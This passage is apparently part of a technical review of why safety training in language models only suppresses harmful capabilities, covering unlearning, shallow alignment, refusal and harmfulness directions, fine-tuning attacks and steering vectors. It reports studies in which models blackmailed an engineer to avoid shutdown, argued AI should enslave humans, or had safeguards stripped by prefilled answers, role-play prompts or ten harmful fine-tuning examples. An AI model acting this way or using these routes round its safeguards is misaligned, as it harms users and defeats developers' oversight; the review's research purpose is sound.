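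The groups also depend on treating toxicity as a single direction. When Yang and colleagues tried three directions in GPT-2, the same neuron often pointed towards toxicity on one and away from it on another, so the neurons could not be sorted consistently. I think the groups are best treated as a way to classify neurons relative to one probe, and I am more confident in the broader finding that the effect comes from very many neurons.

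The main conclusion of the 2024 paper still holds after the correction. Lee and colleagues had already described a shift that comes from many neurons, but they thought it worked by keeping the toxic neurons inactive. In the later account, the many small changes mostly move the output away from toxic words directly. Yang and colleagues infer that training only thinly masks harmful capabilities, so a small disturbance anywhere in the model might bring them back. Their experiments don't test this, and one could argue the opposite, since an effect that comes from hundreds of thousands of neurons might well survive the loss of a few.

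### Many neurons, few directions

*Alignment is Localized* (2025) copied activations from a preference-tuned model into the untuned one at a single layer, keeping only their four strongest components. These components held about 15% of the variance but reproduced nearly all of the tuning's effect on how strongly the model favoured the better answer.

The two results are compatible, because thousands of neurons can each add a little in the same direction. The change is spread across many neurons but may involve only a few directions in the residual stream. The nearly constant shift in GPT-2 also fits this explanation. This is encouraging for steering, because one added vector could hardly imitate fine-tuning if the effect needed hundreds of separate directions. But the experiment measured the relative probability of given answers, which is easier to reproduce than the safety of text a model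 writes freely.

Training also teaches chat models to refuse, which "bypassing" only partly describes. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, 2025) compared pretrained models with their post-trained versions. Factual knowledge stayed in the same places, and the direction that separates true statements from false ones was almost the same. The refusal direction changed, and the pretrained model's version of it had only limited effect in the post-trained model. Post-training thus seems to leave knowledge in place and to build, or at least substantially rebuild, the mechanism for refusing to use it.

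Later training can in turn mask these safety mechanisms. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) studies reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. This training can make them less safe. When the researchers removed neurons associated with reasoning from two such models, R1-7B and R1-8B, harmful answers became less common. Removing a random 20% of neurons made no difference. The models may also have become worse at writing useful harmful answers, which the random removal would not reveal. Still, the result suggests that a safety behaviour can remain in a model without being active, just as a toxic one can.

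### Unlearning often hides knowledge as well

It is perhaps unsurprising that DPO deleted nothing, since it was not designed to. Unlearning methods train a model to lose particular knowledge, such as how to carry out cyberattacks, while keeping the rest. By the strictest standard, the result should be equivalent to a model retrained without the material. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that no existing method reliably meets this standard and that most only suppress behaviour.

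In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (November 2026), Shone and Dunlap looked inside publicly available models that other researchers had put through unlearning. They concluded that most of the unlearning methods "appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it". They tested the models on WMDP-cyber, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous cybersecurity knowledge.

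凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news account of the study, reports that some unlearned models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing on the usual test, where a model picks one of four letters. The researchers then dropped the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the answers. Of 23 unlearned models, 14 still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had got right before unlearning. In some models, cybersecurity text acted somewhat like a hidden trigger and disrupted the model's later processing. In others, the right answer seemed to form in the middle layers and was then suppressed just before the output. Undoing a small part of the changes made by unlearning brought some of the answers back.

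The methods that looked most successful on the usual test tended to work by disturbance, which is a problem for anyone who relies on test scores to show that knowledge is gone. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) similarly reports that standard tests suggested a model had forgotten, but different questions and prompts suggested otherwise. However, nine of the 23 models failed Shone and Dunlap's ranking test, so some methods may remove more knowledge than others, or hide it better.

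These findings don't automatically apply to toxic output, because knowing a fact about software and being disposed to insult people are different things for a model to learn. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) reports poor results from adapting a well-known method for unlearning facts to toxicity. The paper attributes these results to toxicity being distributed across layers and introduces a version that acts on several layers at once. The work on unlearning and DPO suggests similar conclusions, but each needs its own evidence.

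### Does a remaining capability make a model unsafe?

A model's safety in use depends on how often it produces harmful output and how difficult it is to elicit more, so a harmful capability that remains in the weights does not by itself make the model unsafe.

*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that a model can become much less likely to comply with hazardous requests while retaining nearly all of its hazardous knowledge. Its method reduced the rate of compliance with such requests by 91.4% in Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model. The model's score on WMDP-cyber, a multiple-choice test of hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, fell only from 49.32% to 48.01%. The retained knowledge still poses some risk, because a person who had already narrowed a problem down to a few options could ask the model to choose among them. In another model,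 Granite-4.2-3B, hazardous knowledge declined substantially, but general knowledge, as measured by MMLU, also declined.

Angell and colleagues' five models all had some harmful capability, but their failure rates on the first try differed widely, so knowing that a model had the capability was not enough to predict how often it would fail. Removing all understanding of abusive language would also be a strange goal, because a model needs some of it to recognise a threat or help a moderator sort comments.

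When a capability remains after safety training, how durable the safety is depends on who has access to the model's weights. Anyone who can download the weights can train the model further, and may restore the capability without intending to. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) cites work by Doshi and Stickland in which ordinary fine-tuning on unrelated data restored knowledge that unlearning had supposedly removed. So for an open-weight model, evidence that training only suppressed a dangerous capability is a serious reason to doubt the safeguard.

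The inference is weaker for a model that people can reach only through a company's service, because users can change the input text but not the weights or activations. Testers have to measure failure rates to learn whether some text will bring out the capability. The capability still matters to the company, since its own later training could weaken the suppression, as seems to have happened in the reasoning models.

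Keeping dangerous knowledge out from the start would avoid the problem, but only for models trained from scratch. In 2026 Anthropic described GRAM, a method meant to put dual-use capabilities in parts of a model that a developer can remove. The company has not tried it at the scale of its leading models, and it measured results by how well the model predicts text, not by how well it performs real tasks. It also warns that some dangerous capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge to separate. The neuron that produces "John" for both a password cracker and an evangelist is a small example of this entanglement.

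The studies of DPO are weaker evidence about frontier models than their conclusions might suggest. GPT-2 medium has 355 million parameters, and the largest model that Yang and colleagues examined has 8 billion. All four were pretrained models that continue text, and the researchers trained them against one kind of harm, using pairs that differed mainly in toxicity. Lee and colleagues used their toxicity probe to generate the rejected texts, so we should expect training on those pairs to move the model roughly along the probe's direction.

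Commercial chatbots are trained for much longer and on many kinds of harm, and much of that training teaches the model to refuse or redirect requests rather than to finish a sentence politely. A model can comply with a harmful request without using rude words, so the toxic value vectors would have little to do with whether the model complies. Yang and colleagues expect similar neuron groups in other tasks where training contrasts two kinds of answer, and perhaps in models trained with RLHF, but they left this for later work. Heavier training might erase more of a capability, or it might just suppress it more thoroughly. Anthropic measured failure rates of 1% to 4% on harmful requests, which is compatible with both possibilities. Distinguishing between the two would take experiments on the model's weights and activations, which outsiders can't run on a closed model.

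## Why does safety training fail in situations it did not cover?

Safety fine-tuning teaches a model from examples, and users will always ask for things that no example covered. Researchers have four main explanations for why a model then sometimes gives a harmful answer. Training may have changed little beyond the first few words of its answers. It may also have taught the model to behave well only in situations close to the examples. A third explanation is that the model's activations represent harmfulness and refusal separately, so the model may represent a request as harmful and still not refuse it. Finally, later training can weaken the safeguards, even when the new training data is harmless. These explanations overlap, and none of them accounts for every failure.

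### Changing only the start of an answer

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues gave 330 harmful instructions to the chat version of Llama 2, and 96% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". To test how much of the model's safety came from these openings, the researchers took the pretrained versions of Llama 2 and Google's Gemma, which had no safety fine-tuning, and made every answer start with "I apologize, but I cannot". This cut the rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama 2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. The pretrained models had already learned from ordinary text that an apology like this usually leads to a refusal.

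So fine-tuning could make a model look safe merely by making refusal openings likely. To check whether it had done this, the researchers compared each chat model with its pretrained version, one token at a time. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

$$D_k = \sum_{v} \pi_{\mathrm{chat}}(v|x,y_{<k})\,\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{chat}}(v|x,y_{<k})}{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(v|x,y_{<k})}$$

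$x$ is a harmful instruction, $y$ is a harmful answer to it, and $y_{<k}$ is the part of that answer before position $k$. The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. If each token's probability is the same in both models, $D_k$ is 0. If the chat model gives "I" a probability of 0.96 and the pretrained model gives it 0.1, and the other tokens keep their relative probabilities, $D_k$ is about 2.

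Qi and colleagues compared chat models with their pretrained versions on harmful answers generated by a copy of GPT-3.5 that no longer had working safeguards. In both Llama 2 and Gemma, the two versions' predictions differed greatly for the first few tokens and much less after that. Once a harmful answer was a few words long, the chat model continued it much as the pretrained model would have. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

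A little arithmetic shows why this can pass a test. The probability of a harmful answer $h$ is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest given that token:

$$P(h|x) = P(h_1|x)\,P(h_{>1}|x,h_1)$$

Safety training can make harmful answers very rare by reducing only the chance that the model starts to comply, not the chance that it finishes once it has started. Suppose a model starts to comply once in 1,000 tries and then finishes the harmful answer half the time. A tester who samples one answer will almost certainly see a refusal, but 10,000 answers would include about five harmful ones. This fits what Angell and colleagues found when they sampled small models repeatedly, though they didn't test whether the openings of the answers were responsible.

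Standard training gives a model little reason to learn more than how to open with a refusal. People who write example answers don't start to explain a crime and then refuse halfway through. In RLHF, the reward model scores answers that the language model wrote itself. Once nearly all of those answers open with a refusal, training hardly ever penalises what the model would have written after a bad start.

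To fix this, the researchers trained Llama 2 to refuse even after it had begun a harmful answer. They put together 256 harmful instructions, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, the model was trained to refuse immediately. The other half, it was trained to refuse after the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer, which produces text too incoherent for anyone to write naturally. To keep the model useful, the researchers also trained it on its own earlier answers to ordinary instructions.

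The deeper training worked well against the problem it was designed for. When an answer already had five harmful tokens, the original model continued with harmful content 42.1% of the time and the retrained one 2.8%. With 40 harmful tokens, the rates were 57.0% and 4.5%. The retrained model also remained almost as useful on a general test, where a judge preferred its answers to those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%. The training helped less when the researchers added text that a computer had optimised to defeat the model's safeguards. The retrained model still gave harmful answers to 18.4% of those instructions, about half the original rate of 36.5%.

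It is unclear how much of this applies to current chatbots. Llama 2 and the Gemma model are now old, and many newer models reason before they answer, so their first tokens aren't the start of an answer. Some of Claude Opus 5's failures also don't fit the explanation well. In Anthropic's child-safety conversations, the model could recover from a bad start, at least from one message to the next, and the drug questions it answered in too much detail may not have called for a refusal.

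### A small set of safety tokens

Words that matter for safety can also come after the start of an answer. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) had the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B answer harmful questions safely. They then measured how much more likely the chat version made each token in the vocabulary than the pretrained version did, averaged over all positions and answers. They called the 50 tokens with the largest average difference "safety tokens". The top ten include "I", "cannot", "but", "assistant" and a comma.

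The researchers then changed the logits of these tokens as the model wrote, and counted harmful answers to a separate set of harmful prompts. For comparison, they did the same with random tokens.

| Change to the logits | Harmful answers, safety tokens | Harmful answers, random tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.5% | 33.5% |
| Raised by 5 | 0.5% | 35.0% |
| Set so low that the model never picks them | 41.5% | 34.0% |

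Adding 5 to the logits of the safety tokens almost eliminated harmful answers, but it also made those tokens about 150 times more likely relative to tokens whose logits stayed the same. A push that strong towards "I" and "cannot" would probably make the model refuse many harmless requests too. The test did not measure this because it included only harmful requests.

Blocking the tokens had a much smaller effect. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model couldn't refuse effectively with other words, but it still avoided a harmful answer in 58.5% of cases. They call the model in this test Qwen2.5-7B, their name elsewhere in the paper for the pretrained version. If they did use that version, the blocking result is weak evidence about refusals learned in safety fine-tuning. The experiment does show that a few dozen common words are enough to turn an answer into a refusal, which agrees with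 the earlier results on openings.

### Learning the examples but not the reasons

A model can also learn the right behaviour thoroughly but apply it too narrowly. In fictional test scenarios, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute this largely to gaps in the models' safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of chats with a user, but in the scenarios the model acted on its own with software tools. They think that in situations the safety training did not cover, the model falls back on what it learned from web text, which includes many stories about AI systems that turn against people. As evidence, they report that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

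The researchers then gave Sonnet 4 several kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved in scenarios involving blackmail, sabotaging research, and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Amount of text | Average misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also tends to reason about its ethics | about 29 million tokens | about 3% |
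| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The model still gave in 15% of the time, two-thirds as often as before, after training on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI turned down almost the same temptation. Transcripts in which the AI also reasoned about its values worked far better, even though the AI made the same choice in both sets.

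The advice data was least like the test, because the user faces the dilemma and the model only has to discuss it. Yet it worked as well as the largest set of test-like dilemmas, with 28 times less text. Claude had rewritten each answer in the advice data to fit Anthropic's constitution, the company's description of how its models should behave. Without this rewriting, misbehaviour was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training, so the subject of the data alone can't explain the result.

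Training on dilemmas like those in the test also failed to reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. The model trained on advice did better on those audits. Anthropic had trained its released model Claude Sonnet 4.5 on test-like dilemmas, and it then almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. If a developer trains on a test, the test may therefore stop revealing the underlying problem even though the problem remains.

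Varying the training data helped more modestly. Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of software tools the model didn't need, and longer and more varied instructions, to ordinary chat exercises with harmful requests. Training on this mixture improved the model's behaviour in the scenarios somewhat faster than training on the plain chats.

Models can also learn different values from the same examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing the behaviour their developer wanted, then on the usual examples of good behaviour. Two models given identical examples could end up with different values if they had first been trained on different documents. Many explanations of why the answers are good can fit the same set of examples, and a model's earlier training affects which one it learns.

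Anthropic has applied the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* to each of its production models since Opus 4.5, but the problem remains. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey, who works on interpretability (the study of what happens inside models) at Anthropic, gives this as a reason for more such work.

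Most of this evidence concerns AI agents that do something wrong on their own initiative, so it may not apply to models that insult someone or help with a harmful request. Kutasov and colleagues also say that they don't fully understand why their best methods work. Still, Angell and colleagues reworded requests and found that harmful compliance can be just as sensitive to small changes. Training that taught a model to refuse a subject, however the request was worded, should not leave such large gaps.

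### Registering harm without refusing

Another possibility is that a reworded request no longer triggers a refusal even though it looks just as harmful to the model, which Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found can happen in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. Arditi and colleagues had earlier found a refusal direction in the residual stream. Removing it stopped models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Many researchers assumed that this direction also represented whether a request was harmful.

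Zhao and colleagues found a harmfulness direction in addition to the refusal direction. Both come from comparing a model's average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Researchers compute the refusal direction from activations at the tokens just after the instruction, which mark the end of the user's turn. Zhao and colleagues computed the harmfulness direction from activations at the last token of the instruction itself.

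The researchers then steered models along each direction on harmless instructions. Steering along the harmfulness direction could make a model treat a harmless instruction as harmful, while steering along the refusal direction tended to make it refuse without changing its judgement of the instruction. To separate the two effects, the researchers asked the model whether the instruction would cause harm, as well as checking whether it complied. The different effects of steering are stronger evidence than finding two different directions alone.

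Because a model represents harmfulness separately from refusal, it may comply with a request it represents as harmful or refuse one it represents as harmless. The second error is one possible cause of over-refusals like those in XSTest.

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied how a model's harmfulness and refusal directions behave when safety training fails. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two directions were most alike around layer 12 and most different in roughly layers 20 to 28. The paper then examined three well-known types of prompt that successfully tricked the model. Role-play prompts left the harmfulness signal in place but weakened the refusal signal. Persuasively reworded requests did the reverse, while requests disguised as programming tasks weakened both.

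However, when Chua and colleagues averaged the model's activations over the first 32 tokens of each answer, they found a harmfulness signal for all three types of request, although it was weaker for the disguised ones. The model wrote the harmful text even though its activations could have been used to detect it. The researchers found the same arrangement of directions in five model families, then trained models so that the two signals would rise together.

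These measurements don't fully explain why the tricks worked. The reworded requests activated the refusal direction, but the model still complied, so a signal along that direction is not always enough to produce a refusal. Chua and colleagues built the harmfulness direction by comparing harmful answers with benign ones, so one would expect it to respond to harmful text, including the model's own answers. The signal may partly reflect the subject of the text, in which case a news report about the same crime could activate it too. It would still be a useful warning sign, but it would not show that the model had judged its own conduct to be wrong.

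### Losing safety in later training

Developers and their customers often fine-tune a chat model for a particular job, and this can undo some of its safety fine-tuning. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that this can happen even when the new data isn't harmful. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and the chat version of Llama 2 on popular public datasets, including Alpaca and Dolly, which contain ordinary instructions with helpful answers, and LLaVA-Instruct, which contains questions about images. They then gave the models 330 harmful instructions and counted the answers to which GPT-4 gave the highest harmfulness score.

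| Model and new training data | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2, Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2, Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama 2, LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The researchers used each dataset's usual system prompt both before and after training, so a change of prompt can't explain the rise in harmful responses. Safeguards against malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than others. Training on deliberately harmful data did far more damage than training on these datasets, and as few as ten such examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses from 1.8% to 88.8%.

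Adding safety examples to the fine-tuning data helped only partly. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers 21.8% of the time after training on Alpaca mixed with 250 safety examples, and 22.1% of the time with 1,000. Qi and colleagues suggest that a model may forget its earlier training while learning something new, or that training it purely to be helpful may make it less likely to refuse.

Qi and colleagues' 2024 work on shallow alignment adds a more specific cause. When they fine-tuned Llama 2 on harmful examples, its probabilities changed most for the first few tokens of an answer, where safety training had also had most of its effect. They then tried a training objective that discourages changes to the first five tokens. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless dialogue summaries raised Llama 2's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 23.4%, but with the new objective the rate was 3.2%. The model learned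 to summarise almost as well, though its accuracy on arithmetic problems was 37.4% with the new objective, compared with 41.7% with ordinary fine-tuning.

Protecting five tokens saved most of the model's safety, which is good evidence for the shallow explanation, at least in Llama 2. But even without that protection, Gemma's rate rose only from 1.8% to 2.0% after training on the same summaries, so harmless fine-tuning doesn't erode every model's safety to the same degree.

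Wang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a newer model. They fine-tuned the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B on arithmetic problems mixed with harmful examples, and the model's confidence in its safety tokens fell along with its safety. This correlation alone doesn't show that lower confidence made the model less safe, but a method that held the confidence near its original level kept harmful answers to between 5.75% and 9.27% on the StrongREJECT requests, even when up to a tenth of the new data was harmful. The rates were higher on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, ranging from 13.5% to 29.5%.

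Fine-tuning may remove a model's refusals but not its ability to recognise harm. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions and found that this hardly changed the models' internal representation of which instructions were harmful. They used that representation to build a detector of unsafe requests, which matched or outperformed Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained for that purpose.

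Narrow fine-tuning can also cause a different kind of damage, called emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws without mentioning them. The resulting model gave malicious or hostile answers about 20% of the time to a selection of open questions unrelated to code, while the original model never did. Some answers argued that AI should enslave humans. Training on similar insecure code had no such effect when the user in the examples asked for it for a computer security class, so the model seems to have learned something from the apparent intent behind the code.

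Betley and colleagues' models volunteered harmful views in answer to harmless questions, but still refused harmful requests much more often than models fine-tuned to accept them, so the problem is not simply a loss of refusals. The 20% comes from questions chosen because they brought out the behaviour, so it does not estimate the rate in ordinary use. Screening the training data may not prevent misalignment. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) cites later work in which a model became broadly misaligned after training on individually innocuous biographical facts.

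### When could changing activations help?

The clearest reason to expect steering to help is that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. If a model's activations mark a request as harmful but the model doesn't refuse, its operator could detect that signal and push the activations towards refusal. Zhao and colleagues' experiments suggest that such a push can work. It would come too late, or not at all, if the request was so well disguised that the signal appeared only after the model had begun to answer.

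Steering could also help where safety training is shallow, because a vector can act on every token of an answer, not just the opening. But activations aren't the only place to intervene. Wang and colleagues got their large reduction by changing only the output logits, and training on recoveries from bad starts changed the weights.

Steering looks less promising when safety training fails because it generalises too narrowly. Researchers also build steering vectors from examples, so a vector made from blunt requests for harm may do little in a situation that looks quite different. Applying the vector all the time would avoid the need to recognise the situation, but it would also alter harmless answers.

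Whether steering can restore safety lost in later training should depend on what was lost. If the model still detects harm and has only stopped refusing, steering might restore the refusals without more training, although anyone who controls the weights could leave the steering out. Emergent misalignment would need a different vector, because making the model more likely to refuse would not fix a hostile answer to a harmless question.

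## How is a steering vector built and applied?

To build a steering vector against toxicity, operators usually run a model on toxic and non-toxic texts, record its activations, and subtract the non-toxic average from the toxic one. They then subtract a multiple of this vector from the activations while the model writes. This moves every activation by the same amount, whether or not the text is toxic, so newer methods try to tailor the change to each activation or find a cleaner vector. All of these methods require editing the model's activations, which ordinary customers of a commercial chatbot can't do.

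### The basic procedure

1. Collect two sets of texts that differ mainly in the property of interest, such as toxic and non-toxic comments.
2. Run the model on every text and record the residual stream at one or more layers.
3. Compute a direction from the recorded activations.
4. Try several layers and steering strengths on held-out texts, and keep the combination that lowers toxicity most at an acceptable cost in fluency.
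5. Run the model normally, and change its activations at the chosen layer for each token.

For step 2, many researchers record only the last token of each text. As *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) explains, attention brings information from all the earlier tokens into the last one. Others average over every token. The most common calculation for step 3 is the difference in means,

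$$v^{l} = \mu_t^{l} - \mu_n^{l}$$

where $\mu_t^{l}$ is the average activation at layer $l$ over the toxic texts and $\mu_n^{l}$ the average over the non-toxic ones.

This vector contains everything that differs on average between the two sets. If the toxic comments are mostly about politics and the non-toxic ones mostly about cooking, subtracting the vector will also push the model away from politics. Closely matched texts reduce this problem, but no type of prompt makes steering reliable for every input. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compared seven types of prompt for building vectors. All seven moved the average output in the intended direction and none was clearly best, but the effect varied widely between inputs and was often the opposite of what was intended.

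The texts used to build the vector can be synthetic. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (ZhiW, 2026) describes an attempt to stop a small model from repeating itself. Short synthetic examples, with and without repetition, gave a much better direction than the model's own output did.

### Where the direction comes from

ActAdd, the method behind the "Love" and "Hate" example, needs only one pair of prompts. Turner and colleagues pad the shorter prompt to match the longer one's token count, run the model on each, and subtract one prompt's activations at the chosen layer from the other's. They multiply the difference by a number that sets the steering strength and add the result to the activations near the start of the user's prompt. The later layers run as usual, and attention carries the effect to the tokens the model writes. Turner and colleagues add their vector because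 it points towards the behaviour they want. An operator whose vector points towards toxicity subtracts it instead.

Computing a steering vector from one pair of prompts takes little compute, but the result is noisy because prompts such as "Love" and "Hate" differ in more than sentiment. Rimsky and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, instead average the activation differences over hundreds of varied pairs. If each pair's difference is the true direction plus independent noise, averaging $n$ pairs divides the typical size of the noise by $\sqrt{n}$, so 400 pairs would cut it to a twentieth. Averaging doesn't remove a difference that all the pairs share, such as the toxic text always being shorter.

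Some properties have no obvious opposite to subtract. For these, *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues, 2023) averages the model's activations on a single set of target texts and subtracts its average activation on general text. This removes a large offset that all activations share and that has nothing to do with the target. Without this step, the GPT-2 XL vectors for fantasy, science fiction and sports all promoted the same words, including "unthinkable" and "enormous". With it, the fantasy vector promoted "enchanted" and "magical". In GPT-J, centring raised accuracy on six simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital, from 29.2% to 45.7% at one layer, though it didn't help at every layer. A difference between toxic and non-toxic averages needs no separate centring, because both contain the offset and it cancels.

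A third source is a linear probe. Researchers train one to separate toxic from non-toxic activations, and it estimates the probability of toxicity as

$$P(\text{toxic}\,|\,x) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The weights $w$ point in the direction in which the estimate rises fastest, so the operator can subtract a multiple of $w$. An early method of this kind, inference-time intervention (ITI), was designed to make models more truthful. It uses probes to find attention heads whose activations differ between true and false statements, then shifts those heads at every token.

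Good weights for recognising toxicity may be poor ones for changing it. Suppose activations had only two numbers, with a toxic average of (3, 1) and a non-toxic average of (1, 1). Suppose also that both sets have the same bell-shaped scatter, with a variance of 1 for each number and a correlation of 0.5 between them. The best linear classifier then has weights proportional to the inverse of the covariance matrix times the difference in means:

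$$w \propto \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} \propto \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The classifier uses the second number to cancel noise in the first, even though the second number has the same average in toxic and non-toxic texts. Steering with the classifier's weights would also change the second number, and there is no reason to expect that change to reduce toxicity.

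In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues (2026) tried to use a probe direction to switch off backdoors, which are hidden triggers for bad behaviour, in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters. The direction came from earlier work on detecting backdoors, and it did no better than random directions. Backdoors are a different problem from toxicity, but the result is a good reason to compare any steering vector with random ones of the same length. Even for detecting whether a text contains a concept, probes aren't clearly better than simple difference-in-means vectors, which were among the best methods in *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025).

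Researchers can also train the vector, using gradient descent to find the one that most increases the probability of good answers. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) cites earlier studies to argue that trained vectors steer better than differences in means and reduce output quality less. Training them takes more computation and requires examples of the desired output as well as contrasting inputs.

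### Subtracting, removing and re-centring

Once there is a direction, the simplest change is to subtract a fixed multiple of it from each activation:

$$x' = x - \alpha v$$

With the averages above, $v$ is (3, 1) − (1, 1) = (2, 0). The first number stands for toxicity and the second for everything else the model represents. At a strength of 0.5, subtraction moves a toxic activation from (2.5, 4) to (1.5, 4), so its first number is closer to the non-toxic average of 1 but still above it. Subtraction also moves a harmless activation from (1, 4) to (0, 4), which is too far, because its first number already matched the non-toxic average.

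Changing the strength doesn't solve this. A strength of 0.75 brings the toxic activation all the way to 1 but pushes the harmless one to −0.5, and only a strength of 0 leaves the harmless one unchanged. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) makes the same criticism of contrastive activation addition, which doesn't account for how much of the behaviour is already present. Later layers may also handle an activation badly if it is pushed beyond its usual range, because they never received anything like it in training.

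Directional ablation adjusts the amount automatically, by removing whatever component an activation has along the direction:

$$x' = x - \hat{v}\,(\hat{v} \cdot x), \qquad \hat{v} = \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

Here $\hat{v}$ is (1, 0), so ablation subtracts 2.5 from the first coordinate of the toxic activation and 1 from that of the harmless one, leaving both at (0, 4). Ablation treats zero as the neutral value, but the non-toxic average is 1, so it overshoots for both activations. The shared offset that Jorgensen and colleagues describe makes overshooting likely in real models too.

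The affine version measures the component from the non-toxic average instead:

$$x' = x - \hat{v}\,\big(\hat{v} \cdot (x - \mu_n)\big)$$

| Change | Toxic activation (2.5, 4) | Harmless activation (1, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Subtraction, strength 0.5 | (1.5, 4) | (0, 4) |
| Subtraction, strength 0.75 | (1, 4) | (−0.5, 4) |
| Directional ablation | (0, 4) | (0, 4) |
| Affine re-centring | (1, 4) | (1, 4) |

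Re-centring gives the best result here and makes the strength easier to interpret. If the operator adds $\alpha v$ after re-centring, $\alpha = 0$ always puts the activation at the non-toxic average along this direction, and $\alpha = 1$ puts it at the toxic average. But re-centring also erases variation between harmless texts along this direction. An activation of (0.5, 4), which was below the non-toxic average, moves up to (1, 4). The model also can no longer use this direction at that layer to tell an insult from a compliment, which it may need to do if a user asks about one.

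### Choosing the layer, the tokens and the strength

Turner and colleagues tested a vector that makes GPT-2 XL write about weddings by applying it at different layers. It worked at the first layer, was most effective at layer 6, and then became less effective. At layer 6, more than 90% of outputs contained wedding-related words, against about 2% without steering. They also write that middle layers work best, in line with earlier studies, but layer 6 is rather early in a model with 48 layers, so this advice is only a starting point for a search. A plausible reason for the pattern across layers is that early layers have not yet processed the text's meaning, while few layers remain to act on a change made in a late layer.

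Methods that share a name can differ in which tokens they change. Rimsky and colleagues add their vector only after the user's prompt, at every position. The study of scaling in Llama 2 follows their method but adds the vector to every token, including the prompt's. Jorgensen and colleagues change only the final token's activations. Changing the prompt's activations affects how the model processes the request as well as how it writes the answer, so two papers on "contrastive activation addition" may test slightly different interventions.

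The strength is just as hard to compare between papers, because the length of the vector and the typical size of the activations differ between models and layers. For steering stories, Jorgensen and colleagues used a strength of 60 at layer 3 of GPT-2 Small, but 3 at layer 25 of Llama 2 7B. The informal project *What Qwen3-8B says it is when one neuron is pushed*, from the Neuron Persona Library, avoids this problem by measuring each push against the typical length of the residual stream at that layer. It starts with a push 1.25 times that length and, if the reply is incoherent, tries 1, 0.75 and then 0.5 times.

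Choosing steering settings by toxicity alone tends to result in too much steering, because incoherent text gets low toxicity scores. Jorgensen and colleagues chose the settings for each method by minimising toxicity, which treats the methods equally but may not find a usable setting. Quality checks also have to include text the steered model wrote. Harabor and colleagues warn that multiple-choice tests can miss damage to written answers.

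Increasing a steering vector's strength doesn't always produce more of the same effect. Hewitt trained a single vector that steered a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths. In another experiment, two vectors each steered towards a different task, but their sum steered towards an unrelated one. Hewitt trained the vectors to do this, so ordinary toxicity vectors may be much more predictable. Still, an operator shouldn't infer the effect of one strength from tests at another, or the combined effect of two vectors from tests of each alone.

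### Mapping the whole toxic distribution

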